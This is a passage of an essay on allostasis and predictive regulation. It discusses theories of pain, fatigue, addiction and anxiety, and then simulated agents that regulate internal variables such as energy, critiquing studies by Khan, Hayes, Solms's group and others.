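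| Blood normal, drip running | Mistaken | Mistaken |
| Blood too concentrated, but the drip will correct it by midnight | Correct | Mistaken, if the forecast looks ahead to the morning |

The second row depends on what makes a forecast bad. A forecast is bad if it goes against the evidence available when the brain made it, or if forecasts like it come true much more or less often than predicted. A forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain hasn't made a mistake just because the day stays dry.

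On the present-condition view, it is hard to say what is mistaken about some feelings. If a man panics in a safe lift, his heart really is racing, so on Damasio and Carvalho's account his fear correctly reports the state of his body. The mistake would lie in whatever made his heart race. The two views differ more clearly on feelings that seem to concern a particular lack or injury.

### Pain as a command

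Pain complicates the question because, on one theory, it is a command rather than a description of the body. The philosopher Colin Klein argues in *What the Body Commands* (2015) that pains are "imperatives to protect a part of your body", a position known as imperativism. On this view, the pain of a sprained ankle has the same kind of content as an order to protect the ankle, in a certain way and with a certain urgency, until something cancels the order.

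Klein treats pain as an order to protect the body for the sake of homeostasis, in Cannon's sense. Orders can't be true or false, but they can be uncalled for, as when a sergeant shouts "take cover" and nobody is shooting. A pain would then be uncalled for when no part of the body needs protection. His theory also allows for pain in an amputated leg, because someone can give an order that nobody can carry out.

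Prueitt, Sezer and Sacchet (2025), in *Reimagining pain as an allostatic imperative*, keep the idea that pain is a command but think homeostasis is too narrow a basis for it. They use "allostasis" for two kinds of response. A homeostatic response returns part of the body to its earlier steady state, while a heterostatic response, a term they take from the stress researcher Hans Selye, moves it to a new steady state in anticipation of future needs. On their account, pain commands a person to adapt a part of her body that feels under threat, and either kind of response can satisfy the command.

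Prueitt and colleagues rely mainly on two imagined cases. In the first, Asami stretches a tight hamstring in a yoga class. The pain gets worse as she stretches, and she eases off for a moment when it spikes. She then straightens her knee further than before, and the pain fades. Klein had treated stretching as an indirect response, like taking ibuprofen for a headache, because people stretch when they know it will eventually relieve the pain. Prueitt and colleagues reply that newborn babies and many animals stretch without knowing this, and that someone who only wanted to be rid of a pain would be unlikely to make it worse.

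Neither reply is decisive. Judging by their titles, the two works they cite on babies and animals are about stretch reflexes, in which a muscle contracts automatically when it is lengthened. That is different from stretching in a yoga class. Pulling out a splinter also makes the pain worse for a moment, but it returns the finger to its earlier condition. The spike of pain that made Asami ease off is the kind of protective pain that Klein describes.

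In the second case, Nadia is in labour. The pain of her contractions commands her to push, while the pain of a starting tear commands her to stop. Prueitt and colleagues think her body's overall command is to push now and protect the tear later. She has no earlier steady state to return to, because after the birth her body will be neither pregnant nor as it was before the pregnancy.

Labour pain is a better objection to Klein, because resting and protecting the painful part won't end labour. It is also doubtful that the pain commands pushing, since contractions hurt for hours before pushing would help, and midwives often ask women not to push during that time.

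Even if both cases succeed, they show that pain can call for a new state, not that it signals a forecast. Asami's muscle is tight now, and Nadia's baby is already on its way. A hot mug is a better example of pain without a present injury, since it hurts to hold before it burns the skin. Klein can explain that case without allostasis, because an order to protect the hand is useful before any damage occurs.

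Chronic pain is harder to explain because it can persist without any ongoing injury. Klein's theory suggests that the pain is a command that nothing has cancelled. Prueitt and colleagues cite a proposal that people with chronic pain have come to expect pain so strongly that harmless sensations hurt. The pain is misplaced on either account, but if the proposal is right, it should ease as the person learns that a movement is harmless. Prueitt and colleagues add that these patients may have no stable earlier state to return to, which might partly explain why painkillers bring only temporary relief. Doctors would need a way to recognise the patient's new state before this could guide treatment.

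The revised theory also makes it harder to say when a pain is unwarranted, because some adaptation may always be under way. Prueitt and colleagues worry that "adapt" is too broad, and they narrow it with an idea from Pratyabhijñā Śaivism, a classical Sanskrit philosophical tradition. In this view, pain concerns the boundary between what a person treats as part of her own bodily agency and what she excludes from it. But they accept that people are then always subject to pain, much as they are always subject to the need to breathe, and rarely notice it.

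They do predict that whether pain feels good or bad depends on how well the adaptation is going and not just on the intensity of the sensation. To test this, they suggest comparing people whose pain comes with positive feelings, for example during yoga, childbirth or endurance sports, with people whose pain comes with negative feelings. These groups would differ in many other ways. In a cleaner test, a machine would stretch every volunteer's leg to the same angle, and the experimenters would tell half of them that the muscle is lengthening and the other half that it is close to tearing. If the second group found the stretch more unpleasant, its unpleasantness would depend partly on what they expected to happen to the muscle. Klein could accept this result, since he thinks suffering is separate from pain.

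### Pain that people don't mind

People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia feel pain but say that it doesn't matter to them, or that it doesn't seem to be theirs. Klein compares this to depersonalization, in which people feel detached from their own experiences. He thinks their pain is unchanged, but they no longer take their body's commands to be directed at them.

Gerrans (2020), in *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience*, explains the detachment from pain as a failed prediction. The back of the insula registers damage to the body as usual, and the brain expects distress to follow, based on past experience. The distress doesn't follow because the front of the insula, which he thinks turns bodily signals into feelings that matter to the person, is underactive. The person notices that the distress is missing and describes the pain as not hers. Gerrans compares this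 to a delusion in which a familiar face fails to produce the usual warmth, and the patient concludes that she is looking at a stranger.

Gerrans's best evidence comes from opioids. At low doses they affect the front of the insula more than the back, and patients say the pain is still there but no longer bothers them. Some people with damage to the insula seem to have kept their emotions, which is evidence against his theory. Gerrans answers that they have kept emotional behaviour but may have lost the feelings. One of them, a man known as Roger, reacts to each painful stimulus but doesn't learn to fear the next one. This fits Gerrans's theory, though Roger might still feel distress each time and have trouble with learning.

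In asymbolia the body really is damaged, so the pain isn't mistaken on either view. The fault is that the usual unpleasantness is missing. In Gerrans's account, the brain predicts the person's own distress, not what her body will need, so his theory could be right even if distress normally signals only present damage. His theory also has to explain why the brain doesn't learn to stop expecting distress after months of bruises that don't distress her. Gerrans answers that the systems that would correct the prediction aren't working.

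### Fatigue, low mood and confidence in regulation

Fatigue often outlasts any measurable shortage of energy. In *Allostatic Self-efficacy* (2016), Klaas Enno Stephan and colleagues proposed that fatigue expresses the brain's loss of confidence in its ability to regulate the body. In their theory, surprise grows with the square of the gap between the expected and sensed states of the body, and grows faster for variables that must stay within a narrow range. Regulation normally closes the gap, but if the gap persists whatever the body does, as it might in a long illness, a higher level of the brain that monitors regulation infers that control is failing, and the person feels fatigued.

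Fatigue may be useful at first, because it leads the person to rest when her other efforts aren't working. If rest doesn't help either, she may come to believe that she has little control over anything, and Stephan and colleagues think depression can follow. They compare this to learned helplessness, in which animals or people stop trying after repeatedly experiencing events they can't control.

On this theory, fatigue reflects how well the brain's regulation of the body has worked in the past, which is a problem for both views. Suppose a woman has been ill for 50 weeks and well for two. If her brain's confidence were just the share of weeks in which regulation had worked, it would be about 4 per cent now and about 50 per cent after a year of health. If it counted only the last ten weeks, it would be 20 per cent now and 100 per cent in eight weeks' time. On the present-condition view, her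 fatigue in the tenth healthy week is mistaken. On the expected-demand view, whether it is mistaken depends on how quickly her brain should discount past weeks, which depends on how likely the illness is to return.

The evidence since 2016 is limited. In *Refining the Allostatic Self-Efficacy Theory of Fatigue and Depression Using Causal Inference*, Hess, von Werder and colleagues (2024) tested the theory in a preregistered analysis of questionnaires from 60 healthy people. People who felt more in control of their bodies reported less fatigue (regression coefficient −0.48, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.71 to −0.26). When Hess and colleagues adjusted for people's general confidence in themselves, the coefficient was −0.35, and the effect was no longer significant under one of their three methods.

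Hess and colleagues interpret the association between perceived control over bodily states and fatigue as an effect of control on fatigue. But the volunteers filled in the questionnaires only once, so the direction of the effect comes from the theory, and people may equally trust their bodies less because they are tired. No questionnaire for control over bodily states existed, so the researchers added up two scales, one about not worrying over bodily sensations and one about trusting one's body. They also had no data on sleep. The theory predicts that fatigue combined with low general confidence leads to depression. They found no evidence of this, though few volunteers were depressed enough for a fair test.

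Studies of patients have mostly tested related ideas. *Understanding the mechanisms of fatigue in multiple sclerosis* (Danciut et al., 2024) measured how accurately patients could track their own heartbeat and how much insight they had into their performance. Patients with good insight had about a quarter of the odds of high cognitive fatigue (odds ratio 0.26, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.84), after adjustment for anxiety, depression and other factors. Accuracy was not clearly related to fatigue, and neither was insight on a second heartbeat task. The results give some support to the idea that fatigue involves the brain's monitoring of itself, but the study measured insight into heartbeat tracking, which is very different from trusting one's body to recover.

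*Decreased Heart Rate Variability Is Associated with Increased Fatigue* reviews another study, of patients with multiple sclerosis. Variation in the time between heartbeats accounted for about 22 per cent of the differences in their cognitive fatigue but didn't predict their motor fatigue. The study didn't measure confidence. According to *Multiple disconnection syndrome, interoceptive metacognition deficits and fatigue in multiple sclerosis*, a commentary on Danciut's study, up to 90 per cent of people with the disease have fatigue, and it differs from the tiredness of healthy people. The results from the 60 healthy volunteers may therefore not apply to people with multiple sclerosis.

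Mehrhof and colleagues suggest that some people have low mood because their brains go on predicting a shortage of energy after the circumstances that justified the prediction have passed. Activity then seems to take too much energy, so they avoid the things that would show they have energy to spare, and the prediction isn't corrected. If this is right, their mood should improve if they are persuaded to be active and find that they can manage. But Mehrhof and colleagues also cite a study in which low blood glucose worsened people's mood only to the extent that they noticed being hungry, which can be explained without a prediction.

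A bad forecast can also be self-fulfilling. *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like* reviews theories on which the depressed brain is locked into predicting that the body will be out of balance and then bringing this about, through everything from hormones to decisions about the outside world. If a woman expects to be exhausted, stays in bed for a month and becomes unfit, she will be exhausted. Her forecast was accurate but bad to act on, because a different forecast would also have been accurate. Judging it therefore requires knowing what would have happened if she had expected something else.

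### Addiction and a moved baseline

The neuroscientists George Koob and Michel Le Moal used "allostasis" in another sense in *Drug Addiction, Dysregulation of Reward, and Hedonic Allostasis* (2001). They argued that the brain opposes a drug's pleasant effect with processes that lower mood. If the next dose comes before these processes have faded, the person starts from a lower mood than before. Repeated use therefore lowers the person's baseline mood, and they take more of the drug to get back to what used to be normal.

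Suppose a person's mood is normally at 0 and a dose of a drug raises it by 10 units. After months of use her baseline has dropped to −6, so the same dose raises her mood only to 4. She now takes the drug largely to escape feeling bad. Serge Ahmed, Koob and colleagues reported evidence for such a shift in 2002. Rats with long daily access to cocaine took more and more of it, and they would work for electrical stimulation of the brain's reward pathways only if it was stronger than before.

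What Koob and Le Moal call allostasis is a shifted baseline, and it involves no forecast. The person's misery during withdrawal fits the present-condition view fairly well, because her mood and the brain systems behind it are below their normal level even if her blood glucose and temperature are fine. The new baseline can't be a target, like the setting on a thermostat turned down to 16 °C, because she would then feel fine at −6. She feels bad because the old level, or something close to it, is still the standard.

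Forecasting may play a separate part in addiction. Like the rats that warmed up at a cue for alcohol, a man who has stopped drinking might react to his old pub and feel uneasy because his body is preparing for alcohol he isn't going to drink. If a learned forecast is the cause, his unease should depend on the place and fade if he walks past the pub often enough without drinking, whereas a moved baseline should make him feel low wherever he is and recover slowly over weeks.

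### Anxiety about a demand that never comes

Anxiety seems to be about the future, so it should fit the expected-demand view best. When the feared danger doesn't arrive, the anxiety may have been a false alarm based on little evidence, or it may have reflected a well-founded forecast. The person feels the same in both cases.

A hiker becomes anxious whenever she hears a branch snap. If one snap in twenty is a bear, and getting ready is a small burden compared with being caught unprepared, her anxiety is reasonable even though there is usually no bear. On a trail where one snap in a thousand is a bear, the same anxiety would be out of proportion. She can't learn much from ten harmless snaps about which trail she is on, because the chance of hearing ten in a row without a bear on the more dangerous trail is 60 per cent. The chance of hearing a hundred in a row without a bear there is less than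 1 per cent. A long record of harmless snaps can therefore show that her anxiety is out of proportion, but the outcome of a single episode can't.

A record of how often feared events happen can mislead if anxiety changes what the person does. A driver who slows down on ice may avoid a crash because she was anxious, and someone who fears lifts and always takes the stairs never finds out that the lift is safe.

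The simulation in *Allostatic Self-efficacy* suggests another way for anxiety to go wrong. When the simulated brain expected a disturbance but didn't know its direction, moving the set point was no use. Instead it held the existing set point more strictly, making its belief about the right level four times as precise. It then corrected the next disturbance much faster, but it also reacted more to random noise in its signals. A person bracing for something unknown might likewise notice every flutter of her heart. Each flutter could alarm her without good reason, even if her expectation of trouble was reasonable.

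### Forecasts that could excuse any feeling

A defender of the expected-demand view can nearly always propose a forecast that would make a feeling correct. Chronic pain could reflect an expectation of harm, fatigue an expectation of scarcity, and panic in a lift an expectation of suffocation. If the feeling is the only evidence for the forecast, no feeling could count as evidence against the view.

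Researchers could test whether unease follows the forecast by measuring the forecast separately. They could show volunteers a screen whose colour indicates a 5 or 50 per cent chance of a painful pulse of heat on the arm within the next minute, and ask them to bet on whether it will come. The volunteers would also say how well they expected to cope with the heat, and turn a dial to show how uneasy they felt. On some trials, the screen would show a message after 20 seconds that no pulse was coming. If unease follows the forecast, it should be higher when the volunteers bet on a pulse, and once the message appears, it should begin to fall before their heart rate and sweating do.

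The expected-demand view would be in doubt if people who made the same bets, and expected to cope equally well, often differed widely in how uneasy they felt. Many people with phobias say they know the danger is small, so this could well happen. A defender might suggest that a volunteer who is more uneasy than her bets would predict also has an unconscious forecast. That is possible, but a forecast should respond to evidence. If the heat stopped altogether and she watched a hundred safe trials without looking away, her unease should decline along with the forecast. If it didn't, then either her brain was ignoring the evidence, which would make her unease mistaken even by the view's own standards, or her unease had never followed a forecast.

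## Artificial agents built to regulate themselves by prediction

Researchers can read every number that guides an artificial agent, whereas they can't directly read the predictions in a person's brain. They can also build two agents that differ only in whether they anticipate. Several researchers have simulated agents that must keep quantities such as energy within bounds. If the comparison is fair, the results are evidence about whether anticipation works better than correcting deviations after they occur.

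It also matters whether an agent's "body" affects more than its score. Very low blood glucose impairs the brain a person needs to find food. In many computer games, a character runs and aims as well at 1 per cent health as at 100 per cent, and its health matters only because the game ends at zero.

### Self-sufficient robots and a simulated stress hormone

In 1997, McFarland and Spier published a model of how self-sufficient robots choose between needs, in which the urge to meet a need depends on the size of the deficit and on signs that the resource is available. *Embodied cognition and circular causality* (Vernon, Lowe and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. Behavioural autonomy is how far an agent sets its own goals and copes with an uncertain world. Constitutive autonomy comes from an internal organization that keeps the agent in existence, as a living cell does by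 rebuilding its own parts. A robot that finds its own charging point has some behavioural autonomy, but it doesn't rebuild itself.

*Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework* (Khan and Lowe, 2024) describes a simulated agent with two internal variables, Energy and Socialness. Each has a set point of 0.7 and falls by 0.03 a step, and the agent dies if Energy reaches zero. The agent can sense whether each variable is below its set point and whether food or a friend is present, and it can eat, play or explore. A signal modelled on the stress hormone cortisol rises when the agent's observations become more surprising and when its options look almost equally good. In the allostatic versions, this signal moves the set point for Energy.

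Khan and Lowe ran each version of the agent ten times for up to 300 steps. With a fixed set point, the agent survived for 41 per cent of the time on average, or 68 per cent if it could also learn how its actions changed its state. With a moving set point, it survived for 89 per cent of the time, or 96 per cent if it could also learn this.

The moving set point clearly helped, but the results don't show that anticipation was the reason. In the version without learning, the set point averaged about 0.81, so the agent registered hunger almost four steps earlier than it would have at 0.7. An agent with its set point fixed at 0.81 might have done as well, but Khan and Lowe didn't test one. Neither of the agents without learning ever explored, even though exploring guarantees that food will be there on the next step, so the comparison is between two agents that foraged poorly.

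### A small society with moving set points

Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, simulated six agents of a simpler kind together in one world. Each has an Energy level with a set point of 0.7 and a Socialness level with a set point of 0.8, and sees only a narrow strip in front of it. Its urge to eat is the gap between its Energy and the set point, multiplied by one plus a measure of the food in sight. Its urge to touch another agent is calculated the same way, and the stronger urge determines what it does.

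Homeostatic agents keep their set points fixed. Allostatic agents have a cortisol-like signal that rises when their needs are large compared with the food and company in sight. At each step the signal changes the Energy set point, which has to stay between 0.5 and 1.0:

change in set point = −2 × (change in signal) + 0.001 × (0.7 − set point)

Suppose an agent's Energy is 0.5 and it can see no food. With the usual set point, its urge to eat is 0.2. If food has been scarce and the set point has dropped to 0.55, the urge is only 0.05. When food is plentiful, the signal falls and the set point rises, so the agent eats more and builds up a reserve.

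Social allostatic agents also have a signal modelled on the hormone oxytocin. It rises when agents groom one another, and it raises the level of stress at which they start to attack others.

Khan ran each kind of agent 24 times in each of three worlds, for 30,000 steps a run. The first world always had four items of food. In the second, the supply changed by one item every 2,000 steps, from four down to one and back. In the third, it jumped between four and one every 2,000 steps. Across the three worlds, allostatic agents outlived homeostatic ones by about 13 per cent (uncertainty range 0.3 to 26 per cent), and social allostatic agents outlived them by about 29 per cent. The differences were small when the food supply was constant and largest when it jumped.

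Changing the set point therefore worked better than keeping it at 0.7, but the rule for changing it includes no forecast. Once the signal stops changing, the set point drifts back towards 0.7, covering about 86 per cent of the distance in 2,000 steps. An agent that raised its set point early in a good period would have lost most of the increase by the time food became scarce. Khan's agents lower their set point under stress, whereas Khan and Lowe describe an agent that raises it, although the formula they print would lower it. If both directions work better than a fixed 0.7, the benefit may not come from predicting the right set point.

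Two of Khan's other measures are hard to interpret. He measures stability by how far the variables are from their set points, so an agent with an Energy of 0.5 counts as perfectly stable once its target drops to 0.5, even if it has eaten nothing. His formula can't produce a stress threshold below 0.5, yet he reports that social agents averaged 0.45 in the third world and takes this as a sign that they became more sensitive. Perhaps the average counted dead agents as zeros.

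Energy determines what Khan's agents do, and an agent that runs out dies. But the rules don't make a starving agent weaker. It may even move faster, because the stress signal increases its speed. Khan also notes that these agents adapt without any allostatic load.

### Five criteria for predictive allostatic organisation

Khan's agents follow fixed equations. In *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability*, Hayes (2026) trained neural networks on a foraging task and examined their internal activity. The agent has 40 steps on a 7-by-7 grid to collect three resources and avoid three threats. Resources restore energy, threats reduce it, and the episode ends if the agent runs out. At each step the agent receives its energy level, the time, a signal for whether it is on a resource, and noisy directions to the nearest resource and threat.

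Some of the agents use a recurrent network, which has memory because it feeds its activity back into itself. Others use spiking networks, whose units store charge and fire a pulse when the charge crosses a threshold. Hayes also gave the agents a fading record of recent cues, and gave the spiking networks a component that adjusts their responses according to energy.

Hayes derived five criteria from Barrett and Miller's theory of how brains form categories, which connects categories with prediction and allostasis. Hayes tested most of the criteria with probes, simple classifiers trained on the networks' recorded activity. A probe for success, for example, is scored by the chance that it ranks a random successful episode above a random unsuccessful one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect probe would score 1.

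| Criterion | Main result | Hayes's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: early activity predicts later success | 0.715 to 0.802, depending on the network | Supported |
| Compression: a short summary of the activity keeps the useful information | 0.706 for the recurrent network, from 16 dimensions | Supported |
| Functional discrimination: activity differs between situations that call for different actions | 0.984 for standing on a resource, 0.830 for approaching one, but no clean clusters | Supported with a caveat |
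| Allostatic sensitivity: activity carries information about energy beyond the raw reading | 0.927 for low energy, with explicit energy variables left out | Supported |
| Causal involvement: disabling a mechanism changes behaviour or prediction | Success fell by up to 45 percentage points | Partially supported |

Some of these tests are easier to pass than they look. Probes for later success scored 0.760 on the networks' internal activity and 0.757 on the agents' observations alone, so much of the prediction may come from how well an episode started. The fading record of cues, which Hayes built in, scored higher than both, at 0.841. The energy result has a similar weakness, because the probe's data left out energy variables but the network receives its energy level at every step and will naturally carry traces of it elsewhere. Probes for specific events in the next five steps scored much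 lower, at 0.648 for consuming a resource and 0.577 for hitting a threat.

Hayes also disabled parts of the trained networks. Success fell by 45 percentage points when the spiking networks' units could no longer hold their charge from step to step, and by 37 when agents could no longer sense that they were on a resource. It fell by about 4 points without the energy-sensitive component, and by less than 1 point when Hayes neutralized the energy reading. The agents therefore hardly used the only variable representing their bodies. Energy was low in only about a tenth of the steps Hayes sampled, so they may have rarely needed to manage it.

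The study can't show whether anticipating needs worked better than correcting shortfalls after they occur, because it includes no agent that simply looks for food when its energy drops. Hayes compared the trained agents with one that acts at random and one that follows a hand-written rule for approaching resources and avoiding threats. On a measure of robustness across the harder versions of the task, the recurrent network scored 30.0, the rule 10.0 and the random agent −14.6. But in one of the ten versions, the rule did better than every trained agent, although it succeeded only 12 per cent of the time.

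### The agent of Solms's group

Solms's group is developing an agent that plans explicitly. Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues (2023), in *Sophisticated Learning*, tested an early version in a 10-by-10 grid with places for food, water and sleep. Three timers record how long the agent has gone without each, and it dies at 22 steps without food, 20 without water or 25 without sleep. The locations of the resources depend on a hidden season, which has a 5 per cent chance of changing at each step. The agent can find out the season by visiting a hill in the middle of the grid, but it has to learn where the resources are in each season. In this version it knows the exact value of each timer.

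The agent earns as many points for reaching a resource as the number of steps it has gone without it. It loses 1 point for moving to an empty square and 500 if any timer reaches its limit. Suppose it has gone 14 steps without food and 16 without water, with food one step to its left and water three steps to its right. An agent that looks only one step ahead takes the food and dies before reaching the water. An agent that looks several steps ahead goes to the water first, reaching it after 19 steps without water, and then reaches the food after 21 steps without food. Meeting one of the three needs therefore can't make up for neglecting another.

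Hodson and colleagues varied how far ahead the agent planned, from one step to nine, when it already knew the seasons and places. It survived longer when it planned further ahead, which is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that anticipation itself helped. But the agent still planned when it looked only one step ahead, so the study didn't directly compare planning with feedback.

Hodson and colleagues compared four planners on a task in which the agent had to learn where the resources were. Each planner looked nine steps ahead, and trials lasted up to 100 steps. The group's new method takes into account how future observations would improve the agent's map. By the fortieth trial, its agents survived for an average of 40.8 steps, compared with 37.7 for an earlier active-inference method that doesn't take this into account. The average was 30.3 for a planner that also simulates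 learning but plans only for reward, and 27.6 when that planner was given a bonus for exploration.

These agents choose actions partly to reduce uncertainty, which is useful only if there is something to learn. When the map was already known, the reward-seeking planner did better than the earlier active-inference method. Hodson and colleagues think this was because the active-inference agent went to the hill too often. After enough trials, the two active-inference methods performed equally well, so planning to learn made the agent improve faster but did not raise its final performance.

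Solms and colleagues describe a newer design in which the agent no longer has exact information about its own needs. One program keeps track of its body and another of its environment. The agent has to infer how thirsty or tired its body is from a limited set of signals it receives from both programs at each step, and it can be wrong. It can affect the programs only through its actions. It gives priority to the need whose satisfaction would most increase its confidence of surviving, and handles the others by routine. While it acts, it compares the results with what it predicted and changes its plan if they differ.

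Because such errors are possible, Solms and colleagues predict that the agent can come to prefer a place that does it no good. Animals return to places where they have received cocaine, although the drug meets no nutritional need, and many scientists take this as evidence of feeling. To copy the experiment, the researchers would give the agent signals that used to precede a real improvement in its body, in a place where the improvement no longer follows. The agent should infer that it can meet a need there, and should keep returning until the need grows so large that its other signals reveal the mistake.

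This is a prediction. Solms and colleagues report no runs, visit counts or comparison agent, and they call the results they interpret "putative". The test would also provide little evidence about anticipation, because Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals, which have fixed set points, would go back for saccharin in the same way. Solms and colleagues point out that an agent with a faulty sensor could pass the test, and say the mechanism matters more than the behaviour.

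The researchers also claim that the agent has something at stake, because a wrong inference about its needs moves it "toward its own oblivion". In the early version, an agent that died lost 500 points and its trial ended, but it began the next trial with everything it had learned. The simulated body matters more than this penalty because the agent can misjudge it, believing that its thirst is easing while the program that simulates its body records that it is getting worse. But the agent's planning doesn't depend on the simulated water, so a thirsty agent still looks as many steps ahead as one that has just drunk. The researchers could change this by shortening the planning horizon as the needs grow, so that an agent that neglected its body would also become worse at looking after it.

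## Whether planning ahead makes predictive regulation easier to attribute to a machine

The agents that Solms's group built plan ahead, mostly for their own hunger, thirst and tiredness. Other planning programs have no such needs. A chess program looks many moves ahead and a delivery planner looks ahead to the end of the day, but neither forecasts anything about the computer it runs on. These programs have most of what allostasis requires if it is mainly forecasting, but hardly any of it if allostasis is mainly a system looking after itself.

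### Cars, power grids and delayed rewards

Some of Sterling's own examples suggest that a machine can quite easily qualify as a predictive regulator. In a note to his chapter in the Schulkin volume, he compares Bernard's idea of correcting errors to the speed governor on an early steam engine, whereas a modern car, he writes, "preempts driver errors". About a hundred sensors in a BMW send data to a central computer, which calculates the power and braking each wheel needs to avoid a skid. The computer also sets the fuel, oxygen and spark timing for each cylinder to minimize fuel use at each level of power. Sterling likens this to an animal that changes gait to move efficiently at different speeds, and he calls it predictive regulation. In another note he compares the body to a power grid, which shares electricity between places. To do this well, its operators need current information about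 demand and prior knowledge of how demand varies with temperature, time of day and season.

The car does use some anticipatory control. In a petrol engine, one sensor measures the air going in, and the computer works out how much fuel to add before the mixture burns. Another sensor, in the exhaust, detects whether there was too much fuel or too little, and the computer adjusts the next few doses. The heated room with both a forecast and a thermostat also combines prediction with correction. Skid control is less clearly predictive. It may prevent the driver's next error, but the computer often brakes a wheel that has already begun to slip.

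Some electric cars are a better example, because they warm their batteries on the way to a fast charger. A cold battery charges slowly, so the car raises the temperature of one of its own parts to meet a demand that hasn't arrived yet. The navigation program supplies the forecast. Planning makes predictive regulation easier to attribute to the car, but only because the car has a battery whose temperature affects how well it works.

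Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, connects allostasis with planning more directly, writing that a reinforcement learner's ability to adjust its strategy to future rewards instead of immediate gains "mirrors allostasis". By that standard, a chess program that gives up its queen to win ten moves later would also mirror allostasis. But the program is rewarded for winning, and it would play the same moves if its computer were about to overheat.

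Candia-Rivera's formal definition is stricter. It gives the agent a signal, g, that adds up the predicted threats to the agent's own viability:

g_t = E[Σ γ^(τ−t) w·φ(v_τ, ŝ_τ, â_τ)], summed from τ = t to τ = t + H

The agent's internal variables, such as its energy, are v, while ŝ and â are the outside conditions and actions it predicts. The function φ turns these into warning signs, such as energy close to its lower limit, and w gives each sign a weight. H is how many steps ahead the agent looks, γ makes distant threats count for less, and E is an average over possible futures.

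Suppose a robot has 40 per cent of its charge, uses 5 per cent a step and should not fall below 20. Let φ be 1 whenever the predicted charge is below 20 and 0 otherwise, with w at 1, γ at 0.9 and a horizon of six steps. The charge will be 15 per cent at step five and 10 per cent at step six, so g is 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁶, or about 1.12. A controller that only corrected errors would detect no error, because 40 is above 20. If the robot is going to recharge at step three, g is 0. A positive g makes the robot more cautious, or changes how it explores, before any shortage occurs.

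The chess program has no internal variables to put into this formula, so it doesn't qualify. Neither does a robot that displays its battery charge but doesn't act on it. Candia-Rivera distinguishes interoceptive variables, which influence what an agent does, from passive telemetry.

Candia-Rivera also lists four abilities that researchers should be able to measure in an interoceptive machine: tracking its internal state, keeping that state within bounds when something disturbs it, adjusting its learning or decisions to its uncertainty, and changing its goals when its internal state deviates. None of these explicitly requires a forecast. An agent could probably do all four by reacting to deviations as they arose, which would make it a good example of classical homeostasis.

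### Correcting, anticipating and comparing

Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, distinguish three abilities that are easily confused when we say that a machine plans. They describe three imaginary creatures resembling the bacterium *E. coli*, which keeps swimming straight while conditions improve and otherwise tumbles and sets off in a random direction.

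The simplest creature tumbles when it senses less nutrient than it did a moment ago. It only corrects errors and has no record of where it found food, and a chance dip in the signal can make it tumble out of a rich patch.

Another creature has an internal clock and lives in a liquid that gets colder and thicker at night, so swimming takes more energy. At first it tumbles more often at night, as it would in a poor patch. After many nights it has linked one phase of its clock with high energy use, and it moves its energy-intensive chemical work to the warm hours. It slows down before the cold comes, and it speeds up at its usual hour even on an unusually chilly morning. This creature anticipates, but it can't weigh one action against another. If it were moved somewhere with different seasons, its timing would be wrong until its clock adjusted.

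The most elaborate creature simulates the outcomes of different actions. If sunlight dries up the food, it can compare the results of tumbling in a sunny place and a shady one. It may stay in the shade while its food slowly runs out, and risk a tumble only when there is hardly any left. It can also act just to find out which kind of place it is in. Corcoran and colleagues reserve the word "cognition" for this ability to consider what isn't the case.

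Allostasis doesn't require planning, since the creature with the clock already regulates itself by prediction. A horse grows its winter coat in response to changing day length, and Corcoran and colleagues don't suppose that the horse decides to. Planning isn't enough for allostasis either. Corcoran and colleagues give the example of someone who buys ingredients and cooks when she could order fast food, and so stays hungry for longer in return for later benefits. To choose well, she needs a model of what will happen outside her body and how it will change her internal state, whereas a delivery planner needs only a model of the roads and the parcels.

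A warehouse robot can show what each ability adds. Suppose it has 50 units of charge at noon and uses 5 an hour, except during a rush from two to five, when it uses 15. Charging adds 30 units an hour. If the robot goes to the charger only when it drops to 20 units, it will go at 3:20, in the middle of the rush. If it charges from noon to one every day, it starts the rush with 75 units and finishes with 30. If it can also compare schedules, it can skip the midday charge on a day without a rush, or charge at ten when the rush will come early.

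The robot that charges at noon every day may be just a timer, with all the forecasting done by the engineer who set it. The robot that compares schedules gives better evidence of prediction, since its behaviour changes with what is coming. Mice that drink before they sleep raise the same difficulty, but with a robot, an engineer can also look for the forecast in the program. This check matters because we may be able to describe a system as if it made a calculation that it never makes, as Corcoran and colleagues point out about their own theory.

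Planning therefore makes it easier to show that a machine predicts, but not that it regulates itself. The warehouse robot regulates itself because it has a battery to keep charged, and the robot that follows the timetable also has one.

### Whose needs the forecast concerns

The argument that planners are poor candidates for allostasis starts from *Predictive regulation and human design*, where Sterling describes the brain's basic challenge as matching the inner needs of metabolism with the outer needs of behaviour. In his example, when muscles need extra blood, the brain can take it from the gut if the gut is empty, and otherwise from the kidneys. The blood and the demand for it both belong to the body. A delivery planner that sends a van from a quiet district to a busy one looks similar, but the vans and the orders belong to other people.

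Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) write in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* that living things have needs and goals from the beginning, while developers of current AI systems typically impose them later, after training on data that people have selected. Pezzulo and colleagues describe the regulation of the body as a hierarchy that runs from sweating to buying an umbrella. A person who plans ahead by buying an umbrella is extending the regulation already carried out by her sweat glands and blood vessels. A language model that books a taxi in the rain for a customer is not, because it has no body to regulate.

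The order may not matter, though. An engineer could give a robot a battery and make it depend on the charge from its first day of training. Animals didn't choose their needs either, since natural selection gave them bodies that fail without water. Pezzulo and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows which features of the way organisms acquire their models of the world are fundamental and which are accidents of evolution. Their contrast fairly describes how developers build most current systems, but it doesn't show that a machine couldn't have needs of its own.

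The warehouse robot keeps its battery charged only so that it can move boxes, but this doesn't count against attributing predictive regulation to it either. Sterling argues in the Schulkin volume that all the body's regulation serves survival and reproduction, so an animal's regulation also serves a further end.

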